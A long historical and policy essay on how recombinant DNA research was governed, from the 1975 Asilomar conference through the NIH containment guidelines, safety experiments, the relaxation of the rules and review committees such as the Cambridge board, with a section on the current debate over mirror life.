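About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, about 90 of them from the United States and the rest from 12 other countries. Berg decided whom to invite. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the conference ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that discussing hazards mattered more than discussing benefits, and that if the people in the room could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

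Three working groups reported, and they agreed on little. The group on plasmids wanted an elaborate classification of experiments. The group on animal viruses produced two pages, one of which was a dissent by Lewis, and thought that existing rules for tumour viruses would suffice for nearly everything. The third group, on DNA from higher organisms, put experiments with random pieces of an animal's DNA in the highest class of hazard, which would have confined them to a handful of special laboratories. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the pause without such restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Watson's impatience suggests that the pause might not have survived a second year.

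On the first day Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, warned the scientists that the government would ultimately set policy. On the third evening Alexander Capron, one of a panel of lawyers, told them that some regulation was necessary and that the public would insist on a say. He described their highly technical discussions as "counter-phobic behavior". Roger Dworkin of Indiana University then explained negligence, which requires an injured person to show that somebody was careless, and strict liability, which does not. He also discussed workers' compensation and workplace safety law, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have final authority over recombinant DNA research. That remark, which Fredrickson likens to Banquo's ghost, came up several more times that evening and strengthened the scientists' resolve to finish the job themselves.

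The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement. Berg opened the last session at 8:30 the next morning and had until noon to finish. He hoped to avoid formal votes, but Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, forced one by proposing to end the pause and let work proceed with appropriate safeguards. Almost everyone voted in favour. The session then became disorderly as people tried to amend the definitions of hazard from the floor, and one man shouted that his working group's text had "been prostituted". As the first lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen objected that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

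Under the statement, most experiments could resume with safety precautions matched to their supposed danger, and some would have to wait. The new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories, which made the voluntary agreement a condition of funding.

The pause had already lasted seven months when Dworkin spoke, so the threat of lawsuits and outside regulation can't explain why it began. But the threat helps explain why such a divided meeting reached agreement on time. Lederberg had already worried aloud about recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Fear of the organisms and fear of losing control over research both influenced the scientists at Asilomar, and the second probably had more to do with the closing vote.

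### What the organisers left out

In his opening remarks Baltimore also set aside two subjects, the genetic alteration of human beings and biological weapons. Critics have returned to that decision ever since. Sheldon Krimsky argued in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the organisers had turned a broad social question into a technical one about laboratory safety. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Susan Wright stressed how well this suited biologists, who could claim to solve a problem of containment without outsiders. In a 2015 essay, Benjamin Hurlbut argued that people who later treated Asilomar as a model had accepted that scientists should decide which possible futures deserve public attention, while the law follows.

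The excluded subjects were already familiar. In 1969 Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro of Harvard had isolated a single bacterial gene and called a press conference to warn about how such techniques might be used. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, shows that "genetic engineering" was a familiar and rather sinister phrase by the early 1970s. Mertz had heard a lecturer discuss its therapeutic, eugenic and military uses when she was an undergraduate. Members of the activist group Science for the People, including Beckwith, circulated an open letter at Asilomar, but the conference never formally discussed it. They wrote that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely alone and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a real part in the decision.

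The narrow guest list also affected the discussion of safety. When Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked which members of the plasmid group had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted that they had probably all had too little. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris regretted the absence of ecologists with a "global point of view". Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the meeting moved too fast for participants to absorb it. Scientists did not dismiss the danger of that strain causing epidemics until another conference in 1977. They might have reached this conclusion sooner if the meeting had included more bacteriologists and fewer molecular biologists.

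Leaving weapons off the agenda looks worse in hindsight. A member of the Soviet delegation closed the meeting by declaring that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The Soviet Union's secret weapons programme later used genetic engineering to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics. A discussion at Asilomar probably would not have prevented this, but the first item in the Berg letter concerned putting antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked it, and participants were not supposed to discuss who might do that deliberately.

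Berg answered the critics in *Nature* in 2008. He wrote that the organisers had deliberately left these subjects out, partly for lack of time and partly because the applications were still speculative, whereas the risk to public health seemed urgent. In the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir, LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee, concedes that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting semi-private, but he regards these as details. He thinks that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger, and that caution delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. He also thinks that raising the alarm before anyone was hurt gave the public more reason to trust scientists later.

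Berg's reply is a reasonable defence of the agenda, since a meeting that barely agreed on laboratory precautions in four days would not have settled the ethics of altering human beings. It is less convincing about who should have been there, because the organisers could have invited people from outside the field without lengthening the agenda. Twenty-five years later, Russo wrote in *Reconsidering Asilomar* that people still generally regarded the meeting as a success, and it clearly did succeed in getting research going again under rules. The critics were asking a separate question, whether scientists alone should have chosen those rules.

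By the fiftieth anniversary in 2025, historians were paying more attention to commercial interests. Yi argues that these were gaining influence over gene cloning while the scientists at Asilomar debated hazards, and that by the late 1970s complaints about patents and competition were displacing concerns about safety. He quotes a participant who regretted that the conference had done "little or nothing" about what big business would do to universities. About 300 people met at Asilomar that February to mark the anniversary. This time the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with synthetic cells, including a kind that some biologists had just concluded nobody should make.

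### Mirror life

Nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary cells. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and colleagues (38 scientists, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) warned in *Science* against making one and published a 299-page technical report explaining why. Several had previously regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their own research.

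The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an article by the co-hosts of a conference on the subject in Singapore, describes a new runaway hazard and argues the case more carefully than the grey goo scenario did. A mirror bacterium would find less to eat than an ordinary one, which counts against the premise that it could feed itself anywhere. But the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check might not recognise it, nor might the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and most existing antibiotics would probably do little. If it could find enough food, a single escape might therefore be enough for it to spread out of control. The article acknowledges that much of this is extrapolation, and that nobody can confirm the worst of it without making the organism. The scientists at Asilomar had faced the same difficulty, since they would have had to run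 the experiments they feared to find out whether they were dangerous.

In one respect restraint is easier now than it was in 1974. The 2024 group thought the capability was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) puts it at ten to 30 years. Biologists who renounce mirror life are therefore giving up an ambition, whereas Curtiss had to abandon experiments he had already begun. That also makes it a less demanding test, and agreement today is little guide to what researchers will do when they are close to being able to make the organism. The Singapore hosts cite an argument by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI more powerful than today's could considerably shorten the time left.

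After the anniversary meeting at Asilomar, scientists held conferences on mirror life in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out how to govern the research. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has asked for a precautionary global moratorium. Some scientists want a ban, or at least heavy restrictions, as Cara reported in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026).

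The firmest step so far is a funding policy on high-risk life sciences research, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in certain ways. A footnote places the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must also report any such research they fund from other sources, and researchers who fail to recognise and report it in their federal projects can lose eligibility for funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The government acknowledges in another footnote that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to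 publish detailed guidance.

As of late 2026, mirror life is subject to a funding ban in one country and an informal consensus elsewhere, with no binding global rule. Few laboratories could contribute much to making it, which makes restraint easier to maintain, as it did in 1974. But private money plays a much larger part in biology now, so a funder's disapproval has less effect. Nobody has set a date or a test for ending the restraint, which makes sense if the danger is permanent but gives impatient researchers no end point to wait for.

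Deciding what researchers should refrain from is also harder than it was for Berg's group, which could name two types of experiment. Almost everyone who has raised the alarm about mirror life agrees that the finished organism should be off limits, but scientists disagree about how many of the steps leading to it should be too, because research on mirror molecules has good uses. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands, consists almost entirely of mirror-image amino acids. The Singapore hosts would let such work continue and increase scrutiny as research comes closer to an organism that can reproduce.

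## Graded containment: turning a conjectured danger into rules

The Asilomar conference did not settle exactly which precautions each kind of recombinant DNA experiment needed. The NIH advisory committee, later known as the RAC, worked on the question for more than a year, and NIH director Donald Fredrickson issued the result as the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976.

The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reported no known case in which recombinant DNA technology had created a hazardous agent. With no accidents to learn from, the committee ranked experiments by how dangerous they might be and asked for stronger barriers as the potential danger increased.

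Singer (1977) sets out the principles of the guidelines in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. Some experiments would have to wait, as at Asilomar. Researchers could do the others only if conventional methods would not yield the same knowledge or benefit. Because the hazards were conjectural, safeguards should start high and be relaxed only when substantial new information justified the change. NIH was to review the guidelines at least once a year.

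### Physical and biological barriers

Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs. Fredrickson describes laboratories in which people worked with viruses on open tables, drew up cultures by mouth through a cotton-plugged pipette, and ran centrifuges in a mist of *E. coli*. NIH defined four levels:

| Level | Laboratory | Main precautions |
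|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary room, open to the public | Standard good practice on open benches; NIH still tolerated pipetting by mouth |
| P2 | Ordinary room, with limited access during experiments | No pipetting by mouth; special equipment for work that throws up a lot of spray; no children under 12 |
| P3 | Separate from public areas, with air flowing inwards | All work with open vessels inside safety cabinets; gloves |
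| P4 | Isolated building or sealed zone with airlocks | Work inside sealed cabinets; staff change all their clothes on entry and shower on leaving; treatment of all waste and exhaust air |

Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, wondered in the reviewers' comments in the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* whether P1 and P2 were containment at all. Peter Barton Hutt, a lawyer who had worked for the Food and Drug Administration, thought physical containment depended too much on fallible people, and that any real risk therefore called for biological containment.

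Biological containment means using bacteria that can barely survive outside the laboratory and a vector (the plasmid or virus that carries the foreign DNA) that cannot easily move into other bacteria. The levels are named after *E. coli* K-12, a strain that came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s and had since spread to laboratories around the world.

EK1, the lowest level, was ordinary K-12 with a vector that does not transfer itself. K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy gut, but it survives the trip through and might pass its plasmid to the gut's own bacteria on the way. NIH advised people taking antibiotics or with certain digestive conditions to avoid the work, because K-12 might settle more easily in them.

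For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium, the vector or both, and show in laboratory tests that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 set the same limit but required confirmation from tests in animals, including primates or humans, and in other relevant environments.

If a technician accidentally swallows 1,000 bacteria of a strain that only just meets the EK2 limit, the chance that any of them perpetuates the foreign DNA is about 1 in 100,000. A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so if someone poured it down the drain without sterilising it, about 10,000 of them could perpetuate the DNA. The limit protects well against small laboratory accidents but much less against large spills, which is a reason to restrict volume as well.

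According to the *Summary*, the committee chose the figure of one in 100 million because laboratories could realistically measure it. The committee didn't derive the figure from any estimate of how many escaped bacteria would be dangerous.

### One experiment, from the table to the bench

In a "shotgun" experiment, a researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA, puts the fragments into bacteria at random and searches the resulting colonies for the gene of interest. The required containment depended mainly on where the DNA came from. These are the main entries in Singer's summary:

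| Source of the DNA | Containment for a shotgun experiment |
|---|---|
| Primates, including humans | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants and simpler organisms, if harmless | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

A biologist looking for a chicken gene therefore needed a P3 laboratory and an EK2 strain. In her grant application she had to estimate the hazard and describe the containment she planned. A committee at her institution certified the laboratory, and NIH's reviewers judged the hazard themselves. She then had to obtain a strain, and as of January 1977 NIH had certified only three EK2 combinations, two of which used the same bacterium.

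The requirements were strictest at the start, when she knew least about her material, and she could reduce them by learning more. If she purified the fragment she wanted until it made up at least 99% of the DNA by weight, and showed that it carried no harmful genes, she could lower the containment by one step, either to P2 with EK2 or to P3 with EK1. Once she had isolated the right colony and characterised it rigorously, P2 with EK1 was enough.

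The same search for a human gene was much harder to arrange. Nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for certification, so the work had to take place in one of the country's few P4 facilities.

NIH put six classes of experiment off limits:

1. Using DNA from dangerous pathogens (classes 3 to 5 on the federal Center for Disease Control's five-point scale) or from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as moderate risk.
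2. Deliberately cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom.
3. Using DNA from a plant pathogen in ways likely to make it more virulent or able to attack more species.
4. Deliberately releasing any organism that contained recombinant DNA.
5. Giving microbes a drug resistance that they were not known to acquire naturally, if this could undermine the drug's use in medicine or farming.
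6. Growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make harmful products, unless the advisory committee made an exception for work of direct benefit to society.

The committee's draft had been less strict on the fourth point and would have allowed a release once controlled tests left no reasonable doubt of safety.

At first, the Guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money. An interagency committee later persuaded the other federal agencies to adopt the Guidelines for the research they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Private companies could choose whether to comply.

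### The reasoning behind the ranking

The committee put primate DNA at the top because a primate gene was more likely than a fish gene to have an effect in a human body, and because primate tissue might harbour viruses that infect people. Embryos are less likely to have picked up viruses, so their DNA needed weaker containment than DNA from adults.

When an experiment involved a known pathogen, the new organism had to have at least the containment that researchers normally gave its more dangerous parent. The purity of the DNA mattered because a random mixture of fragments might include an undetected harmful gene. Experiments with bacteria that already swapped genes with *E. coli* called for lower containment because they would probably not produce anything new to nature.

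These reasons are sensible, but they support a ranking of concerns and don't establish the size of the risk. The committee acknowledged this in the introduction to the Guidelines, writing that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon". It had voted at La Jolla in December 1975, going item by item through three drafts printed side by side.

Even the ranking of the riskiest experiments was doubtful. A primate gene in an escaped bacterium could hurt someone only if it worked there, and by 1976 researchers had little evidence that genes from complex organisms worked properly in bacteria. The rule for purified DNA also treated one step of physical containment as equivalent to one step of biological containment, though nobody had measured whether the two reduced the risk by similar amounts. Britain's experts, working with much the same information, did not specifically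 prohibit any experiments but defined the lower levels of physical containment somewhat more strictly.

Because the scale rested on judgement, its strictness depended on how the judges treated uncertainty. Daniel Callahan, a philosopher who reviewed the draft, argued that uncertainty should favour the "worriers" over the researchers, and by that standard he found the rules reasonable. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, did not find them reasonable. In a version of the runaway argument, he said that vectors would escape sooner or later and that nobody could then halt them the way a government could halt the production of DDT. He wanted researchers to switch to a microbe that had no association with humans or animals. Paul Berg replied that biologists understood *E. coli* better than any alternative, and that developing a new host would not answer the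 questions about risk.

NIH officials had an answer to Sinsheimer based on competition between bacteria. Foreign DNA is usually a burden, so a bacterium that carries it should grow a little more slowly than its rivals. In the impact statement, they calculated that a new strain that starts as 90% of a population but grows 10% more slowly than its natural counterpart would fall to one in a million after 207 generations. With a generation every hour, that takes between eight and nine days. Exponential growth therefore works against the escaped organism, which undercuts the premise that one release is enough. The argument fails if the foreign gene is an advantage, as antibiotic resistance is in a hospital, but one of the six prohibitions covered much of that case.

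### Testing the fears

Roy Curtiss, who had halted his own experiments in 1974, proposed splitting the danger into the probabilities that an organism would escape, survive outside, and then do harm. The overall risk is the product of the three, so it is small if any one of them is tiny.

Curtiss worked on the problem of bacterial survival himself. His group built χ1776, a strain of K-12 named for the American bicentennial, which became the first weakened bacterium that NIH certified for EK2 work with plasmids. The strain cannot make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall, so growing cells burst unless the acid is supplied. It also needs a supply of thymine or a closely related compound to make DNA, and bile salts kill it.

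Killing the bacterium wasn't enough, because its plasmid might pass to another bacterium first. The *Summary* suggests a test for this. The researcher mixes the weakened strain, whose plasmid carries an easily detected marker gene, with a second strain that can trigger the plasmid's transfer and a third that can receive it. The medium lacks the two nutrients that the weakened strain needs. The researcher then tracks the marker gene over time in all three strains.

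χ1776 was awkward to grow, but people did use it. In *Transformation of rat embryo fibroblasts by cloned polyoma virus DNA fragments*, published in 1980, the researchers grew their viral DNA in it. Hager, Chang and colleagues (1979), in *Molecular cloning of the Harvey sarcoma virus closed circular DNA intermediates*, used another approved EK2 host, with a form of the bacterial virus lambda, to copy the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in rodents.

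A workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 examined the third probability, harm. The participants included specialists in gut infections, whom Asilomar had largely lacked. They concluded that inserting DNA would not turn K-12 into a bacterium that causes epidemics. A successful pathogen has to stick to the gut wall, resist the body's defences and spread from person to person, which takes many genes working together. K-12 had lost several of these abilities during its decades in the laboratory. Researchers had already tried adding genes from *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, and had not produced a strain that made anyone ill.

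Participants in the Falmouth workshop dealt with the most frightening scenario, an epidemic of K-12 itself. They said much less about whether K-12 might pass its plasmid to hardier gut bacteria, or whether a strain that made a toxin or hormone could harm the one person who swallowed it. Some later complained that people were citing the workshop as if it had settled those questions too.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, ran the most direct test. They examined whether bacteria carrying the whole genome of a tumour virus could give an animal the virus, which is close to what Robert Pollack had feared from Berg's experiment in 1971. Rowe had said when he reviewed the draft Guidelines that the risks were real and needed testing, and Handler had suggested deliberately doing the most worrying experiments inside a P4 laboratory. Rowe and Martin chose polyoma, a mouse virus that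 causes tumours in newborn laboratory rodents and does not appear to infect people. Mice catch it very easily, which makes them sensitive detectors of the virus.

The team first needed a baseline. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, report that injected bare viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the intact virus at infecting mice. Even so, a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of a microgram was enough to infect half of them. Animals that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times that dose, were not infected.

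The main experiment took place in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, once the centre of the American biological weapons programme. A local resident sued to prevent it, but in 1978 a federal judge refused to intervene. The researchers put polyoma DNA into weakened *E. coli*, using plasmids in one set of tests and phage lambda in the other. They fed the bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them, then checked the animals' blood for antibodies to the virus.

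The two papers appeared in *Science* in March 1979. The living bacteria did not infect the mice by either route. Polyoma DNA in a plasmid became infectious only after the researchers cut it free and injected it. Injections of lambda phage or its DNA did infect some mice when the phage carried two copies of the viral genome end to end, which allowed a complete copy to come loose. Even then, the injections infected mice far less efficiently than the virus itself.

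This was reassuring about the fear that started the controversy, since a laboratory worker is much more likely to swallow bacteria than to be injected with purified phage. But lambda, which normally infects only bacteria, had delivered an animal virus to an animal. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon questioned in *Nature* later that year whether the recent experiments had assessed all the risks. Their doubt was reasonable, because the team had tested one virus in one species of bacterium, and the results gave no information about bacteria that make hormones or toxins.

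These tests came late partly because of the rules. In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the controls agreed at Asilomar limited experiments so severely that they made it harder to find out what the risks were.

### How the rules came down

NIH had promised to review the rules every year but had not said how it would change them. LeRoy Walters, in his foreword to the same memoir, thinks this caused more trouble than the strictness of the original rules, because a proposal to revise them could look like an attempt to violate them. An activist Secretary of HEW and a Congress that seemed ready to create a new regulator may also have slowed revision. By early 1979 Maxine Singer worried that NIH was relaxing the rules too slowly and that the RAC was starting to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

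In the first major revision, in December 1978, NIH lowered the containment required for most experiments, exempted several classes and allowed its director to make exceptions to the prohibitions. In 1979 it lifted the ban on cloning cancer genes from viruses. According to The Scientist, that ban was why Janet Mertz had never cloned in *E. coli* the hybrid DNA she made in 1972. From January 1980, researchers could do most K-12 experiments at P1, on an ordinary bench, including the search for a chicken gene that had required a P3 laboratory about four years earlier. NIH soon exempted most K-12 experiments as well.

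Some of the organisers of Asilomar were among those who proposed, in 1980 and 1981, abolishing the RAC and making the Guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and the RAC's new chairman, the former congressman Ray Thornton, kept both but relaxed the rules again. By about 1982, in Walters's account, only a few vestiges of the original oversight remained, and local institutions were responsible for those.

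The old scale remained in the text of the Guidelines. In the 2002 edition, *Appendix I* still sets the EK2 limit at one in 100 million, while the National Institutes of Health's *Appendix C. Exemptions* lists K-12 systems among the exempt classes.

### New evidence or commercial pressure?

The National Library of Medicine gives the usual explanation, that within a few years researchers' experience showed the dangers to be minimal. The Falmouth meeting and the polyoma results support this explanation. So does the 1977 discovery that long stretches of other DNA interrupt many animal genes. Bacteria can't remove these interruptions, so an animal gene that accidentally got into a bacterium was even less likely to work than people had thought. Singer's impatience also supports the explanation, since she had been among the first to urge caution.

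The historian Susan Wright disagrees. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), which examines the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain, she argues that the science remained too uncertain throughout to dictate any particular policy. She attributes policy instead to the interests of leading researchers and industry, and to each country's fear of falling behind the others. Her book *Molecular Politics* places the field's entry into business between 1976 and 1979, followed by a "Cloning Gold Rush" from 1979 to 1982.

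The dates give her some support. Fredrickson was considering commercial questions before the first big revision. In November 1977 he completed an analysis of patent policy, the National Institutes of Health's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977). The polyoma papers came out two months after the revised rules took effect, so the published evidence cannot have prompted that revision, though officials may well have heard the results early because NIH's own scientists were doing the work. The Falmouth meeting, held eighteen months before the revision, could have prompted it.

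Hormones are a better test of the two explanations. In 1976 officials listed them among the proteins that might prove harmful if a bacterium made them. In 1978 Genentech and its academic partners announced that they had made human insulin in *E. coli*, and by 1980 Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily sending the RAC their plans for large-scale production. Neither Falmouth nor the polyoma experiments had shown that hormone-making bacteria were safe to swallow. The companies had good arguments that they were, such as that the gut breaks down insulin, but these again rested on judgement. Attitudes probably changed more because of the product's value than because of any test.

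Other countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, which is harder to interpret because scientific results and commercial rivalry both cross borders, so either explanation predicts it. Britain is the most informative case because trade unions represented laboratory workers on its advisory group. British policy differed from American policy until 1978 and then converged with it, and Wright argues that competitive pressure overrode the unions' reservations. If Wright is right, the people most exposed to the hazard were overruled rather than persuaded, which weakens the view that the rules were relaxed because of the evidence.

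Still, Wright's explanation works better for the later relaxations than for the first. In 1978 the industry was a few small companies, and the Supreme Court decision and federal law that made widespread patenting in biology possible both date from 1980. Academic biologists already wanted relief from rules that made their work slow and expensive, and after Falmouth they had a respectable case. NIH would probably have lowered the containment levels for K-12 even if nobody had expected to make money from the research, but would have been much less likely to dismantle nearly all the other rules by 1982.

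## Review committees: who decides, and with what power

As NIH relaxed its recombinant DNA rules, it left more decisions to review committees, standing bodies that examine research proposals before the work begins. A committee's power depends on who sits on it, what researchers have to send it, whether its decisions are binding, and who can punish those who ignore them. Even a committee with eminent members and binding authority can do little if researchers don't have to tell it what they are doing or can ignore its decisions without penalty.

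The recombinant DNA controversy led to three kinds of review body. The RAC advised NIH. Each institution that did the research set up an institutional biosafety committee. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), appointed a board of residents.

| Body | Who sat or sits on it | What researchers must submit | Does its decision bind? | Who can punish |
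|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAC at its founding | Scientists | Very little at first; later, weakened strains and requests for exceptions | No, the NIH director decided | NIH, through grants |
| Institutional biosafety committee, under current rules | At least five people, two of them from outside the institution | Recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA work that is not exempt | Yes, where the rules require its approval | The institution, and NIH through grants |
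| Cambridge board, 1976–77 | Nine residents | Nothing automatically; the board could ask for reports and laboratory plans | No, it advised the city | The city, once it had passed a law |

### The RAC's first years

The RAC dates from 7 October 1974. Its charter made it responsible for advising on a programme to evaluate the hazards, ways to keep the new molecules from spreading, and guidelines for researchers. The Berg letter had proposed the same three tasks about ten weeks earlier, in nearly the same words. This match is unusually direct documentary evidence that fear of the technology led to the committee's creation.

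All twelve members at the committee's first meeting were scientists, and several did the kind of research they would regulate. David Hogness, who had signed the Berg letter, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the first draft of the guidelines. Fredrickson quotes another member, Waclaw Szybalski, recalling that he had voted against the Asilomar statement. The committee adopted the statement the day after that vote.

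Outsiders could still influence the RAC by writing to it. After it produced a draft in July 1975, most of those who wrote to criticize the rules called them too lax, and the RAC appointed a new subcommittee to revise them. But no one was required to act on the letters. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (1981), which advised Congress on technology, people complained after the first Guidelines came out that the public had too little involvement.

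*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how NIH responded. In December 1978, 14 new members joined the RAC, six of whom were not biologists. From that month, anyone's proposal to change the Guidelines had to appear in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, at least 30 days before a RAC meeting. The committee discussed the proposal in open session. These changes made the RAC a much more public body, but it gained no formal power, and the NIH director made the final decision.

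In 1981 the RAC considered whether anyone should have the power to punish violations of the Guidelines. David Baltimore, an organiser of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group led by Susan Gottesman disagreed, and she proposed a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The RAC chose her version 17 to 3 in February 1982. Without that vote, the Guidelines would have become much like the codes of medical ethics that had failed to protect research subjects before 1974.

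That June, the committee decided not to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. Members thought the 1972 convention already covered it. This was a weak reason, because the convention binds governments, and Congress did not make such work a crime for private individuals until 1990. As at Asilomar, the people in charge of safety left deliberate misuse for others to address.

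### The Cambridge board

By then, Cambridge had tried a more radical way of deciding who should sit on a committee. In 1976 Harvard planned to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA research. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, a debate over the plan and an exposé in a local weekly led the city council to hold two hearings before overflowing audiences. The first was on 23 June, the day NIH issued its Guidelines. At the second, on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed the two highest levels of physical containment, P3 and P4. It also voted to set up an Experimentation Review Board.

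The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the members. His letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) is a rare record of someone working out who should judge a technical danger. Some people wanted supporters and opponents of the research together with a few neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Others wanted a panel of biologists. He rejected that too, because biologists were the ones disagreeing about the hazard, and it would be extremely hard to find any who had not already made up their minds. He also worried about letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

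Sullivan therefore picked residents from different parts of the city. The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit* reports that he called them nine laymen, which is a little misleading. They included the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and a nun from the board of a local hospital. Sheldon Krimsky, who later criticised the Asilomar organisers in *Genetic Alchemy*, was also a member. None was a molecular biologist, but the board had some of the medical experience that Asilomar had lacked.

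The board had to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could ask Harvard and MIT for their committees' reports and for laboratory designs, but it could not issue orders. It could also hire consultants if Sullivan approved. Sullivan also wanted the universities to invite the health commissioner to their biosafety committees' meetings and to send him the minutes promptly. NIH did not require institutions to publish such minutes until 2025.

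The board had two months to report, but took until January 1977. It recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH Guidelines with some extra conditions. The city's rules went beyond NIH's. For example, they required specific safety training and gave laboratory technicians, who were the most likely to be infected if an organism escaped, a representative on the universities' committees.

The Harvard Crimson found that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both admired the board's work. Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had "exercised sober judgement". The episode is good evidence that people outside a field can learn enough to review its safety rules. It is weaker evidence of how much power they would have had in a real conflict, because the board reached a conclusion the universities could accept, and its power to refuse was never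 tested.

The council turned the recommendations into a city ordinance in February 1977. Unlike NIH's rules, the ordinance applied to everyone in the city, whether or not they had a federal grant. A permanent Biohazards Committee took over from the board. Dahl (1977) reports in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* that three former board members urged the committee that December to review the research broadly.

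### Why the federal bills failed

Congress considered regulating the research nationwide, as Cambridge had done within the city. Johnson describes a wide variety of bills introduced in 1977 and 1978, including proposals to stop all the research until its risks had been assessed and proposals to license researchers and certify laboratories. Four congressional committees held extensive hearings. S. 1217 in the Senate and H.R. 11192 in the House made it through committee, but neither reached the floor.

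Johnson records the outcome but doesn't explain it. The timing suggests a partial explanation. The Falmouth workshop met in June 1977 and reached reassuring conclusions. The Senate committee still sent S. 1217 forward in July, but by October Senator Robert Byrd had asked for the bill to be set aside. In between, biologists had lobbied hard against it, and the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) was prominent in that effort. They now had respectable evidence that the danger was smaller than people had feared, which gave undecided senators a reason to wait.

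Supporters of legislation also disagreed about what it should do. Scientists and universities who could accept a federal law wanted a single national standard that would override local ones, while people who admired the Cambridge ordinance wanted cities to remain free to set stricter rules. In December 1978, NIH relaxed its rules and put more outsiders on the RAC, which made a new law seem less urgent to both groups.

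In January 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a much weaker bill, S. 2234, which would only have required companies and others outside the Guidelines to tell the government what they were doing. Congress took no action on it. It seems likely that the fear behind the legislation had faded, and that by then a growing industry had its own reasons for keeping its plans private. If the earlier bills had failed mainly because they were too strict, a simple duty to notify should have had a better chance.

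This left privately funded work outside federal control unless a company volunteered. Most companies did, according to Johnson, and some states and cities had their own rules. But a company could avoid review by setting up in a town that had no ordinance. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that leaders of three national religious organisations complained in 1980 that no government body was "exercising adequate oversight or control". A presidential commission investigated and found federal oversight of the biohazards adequate for both research and industrial production, though much of the oversight of companies depended on their goodwill.

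### From laboratory bacteria to patients

As NIH exempted more laboratory work, the RAC had less of its original job to do. From January 1980, many researchers who used the standard laboratory strain had to notify only their own institution's committee. In 1981 the RAC exempted the strain altogether, after a letter from representatives of these local committees, who evidently saw little point in reviewing it.

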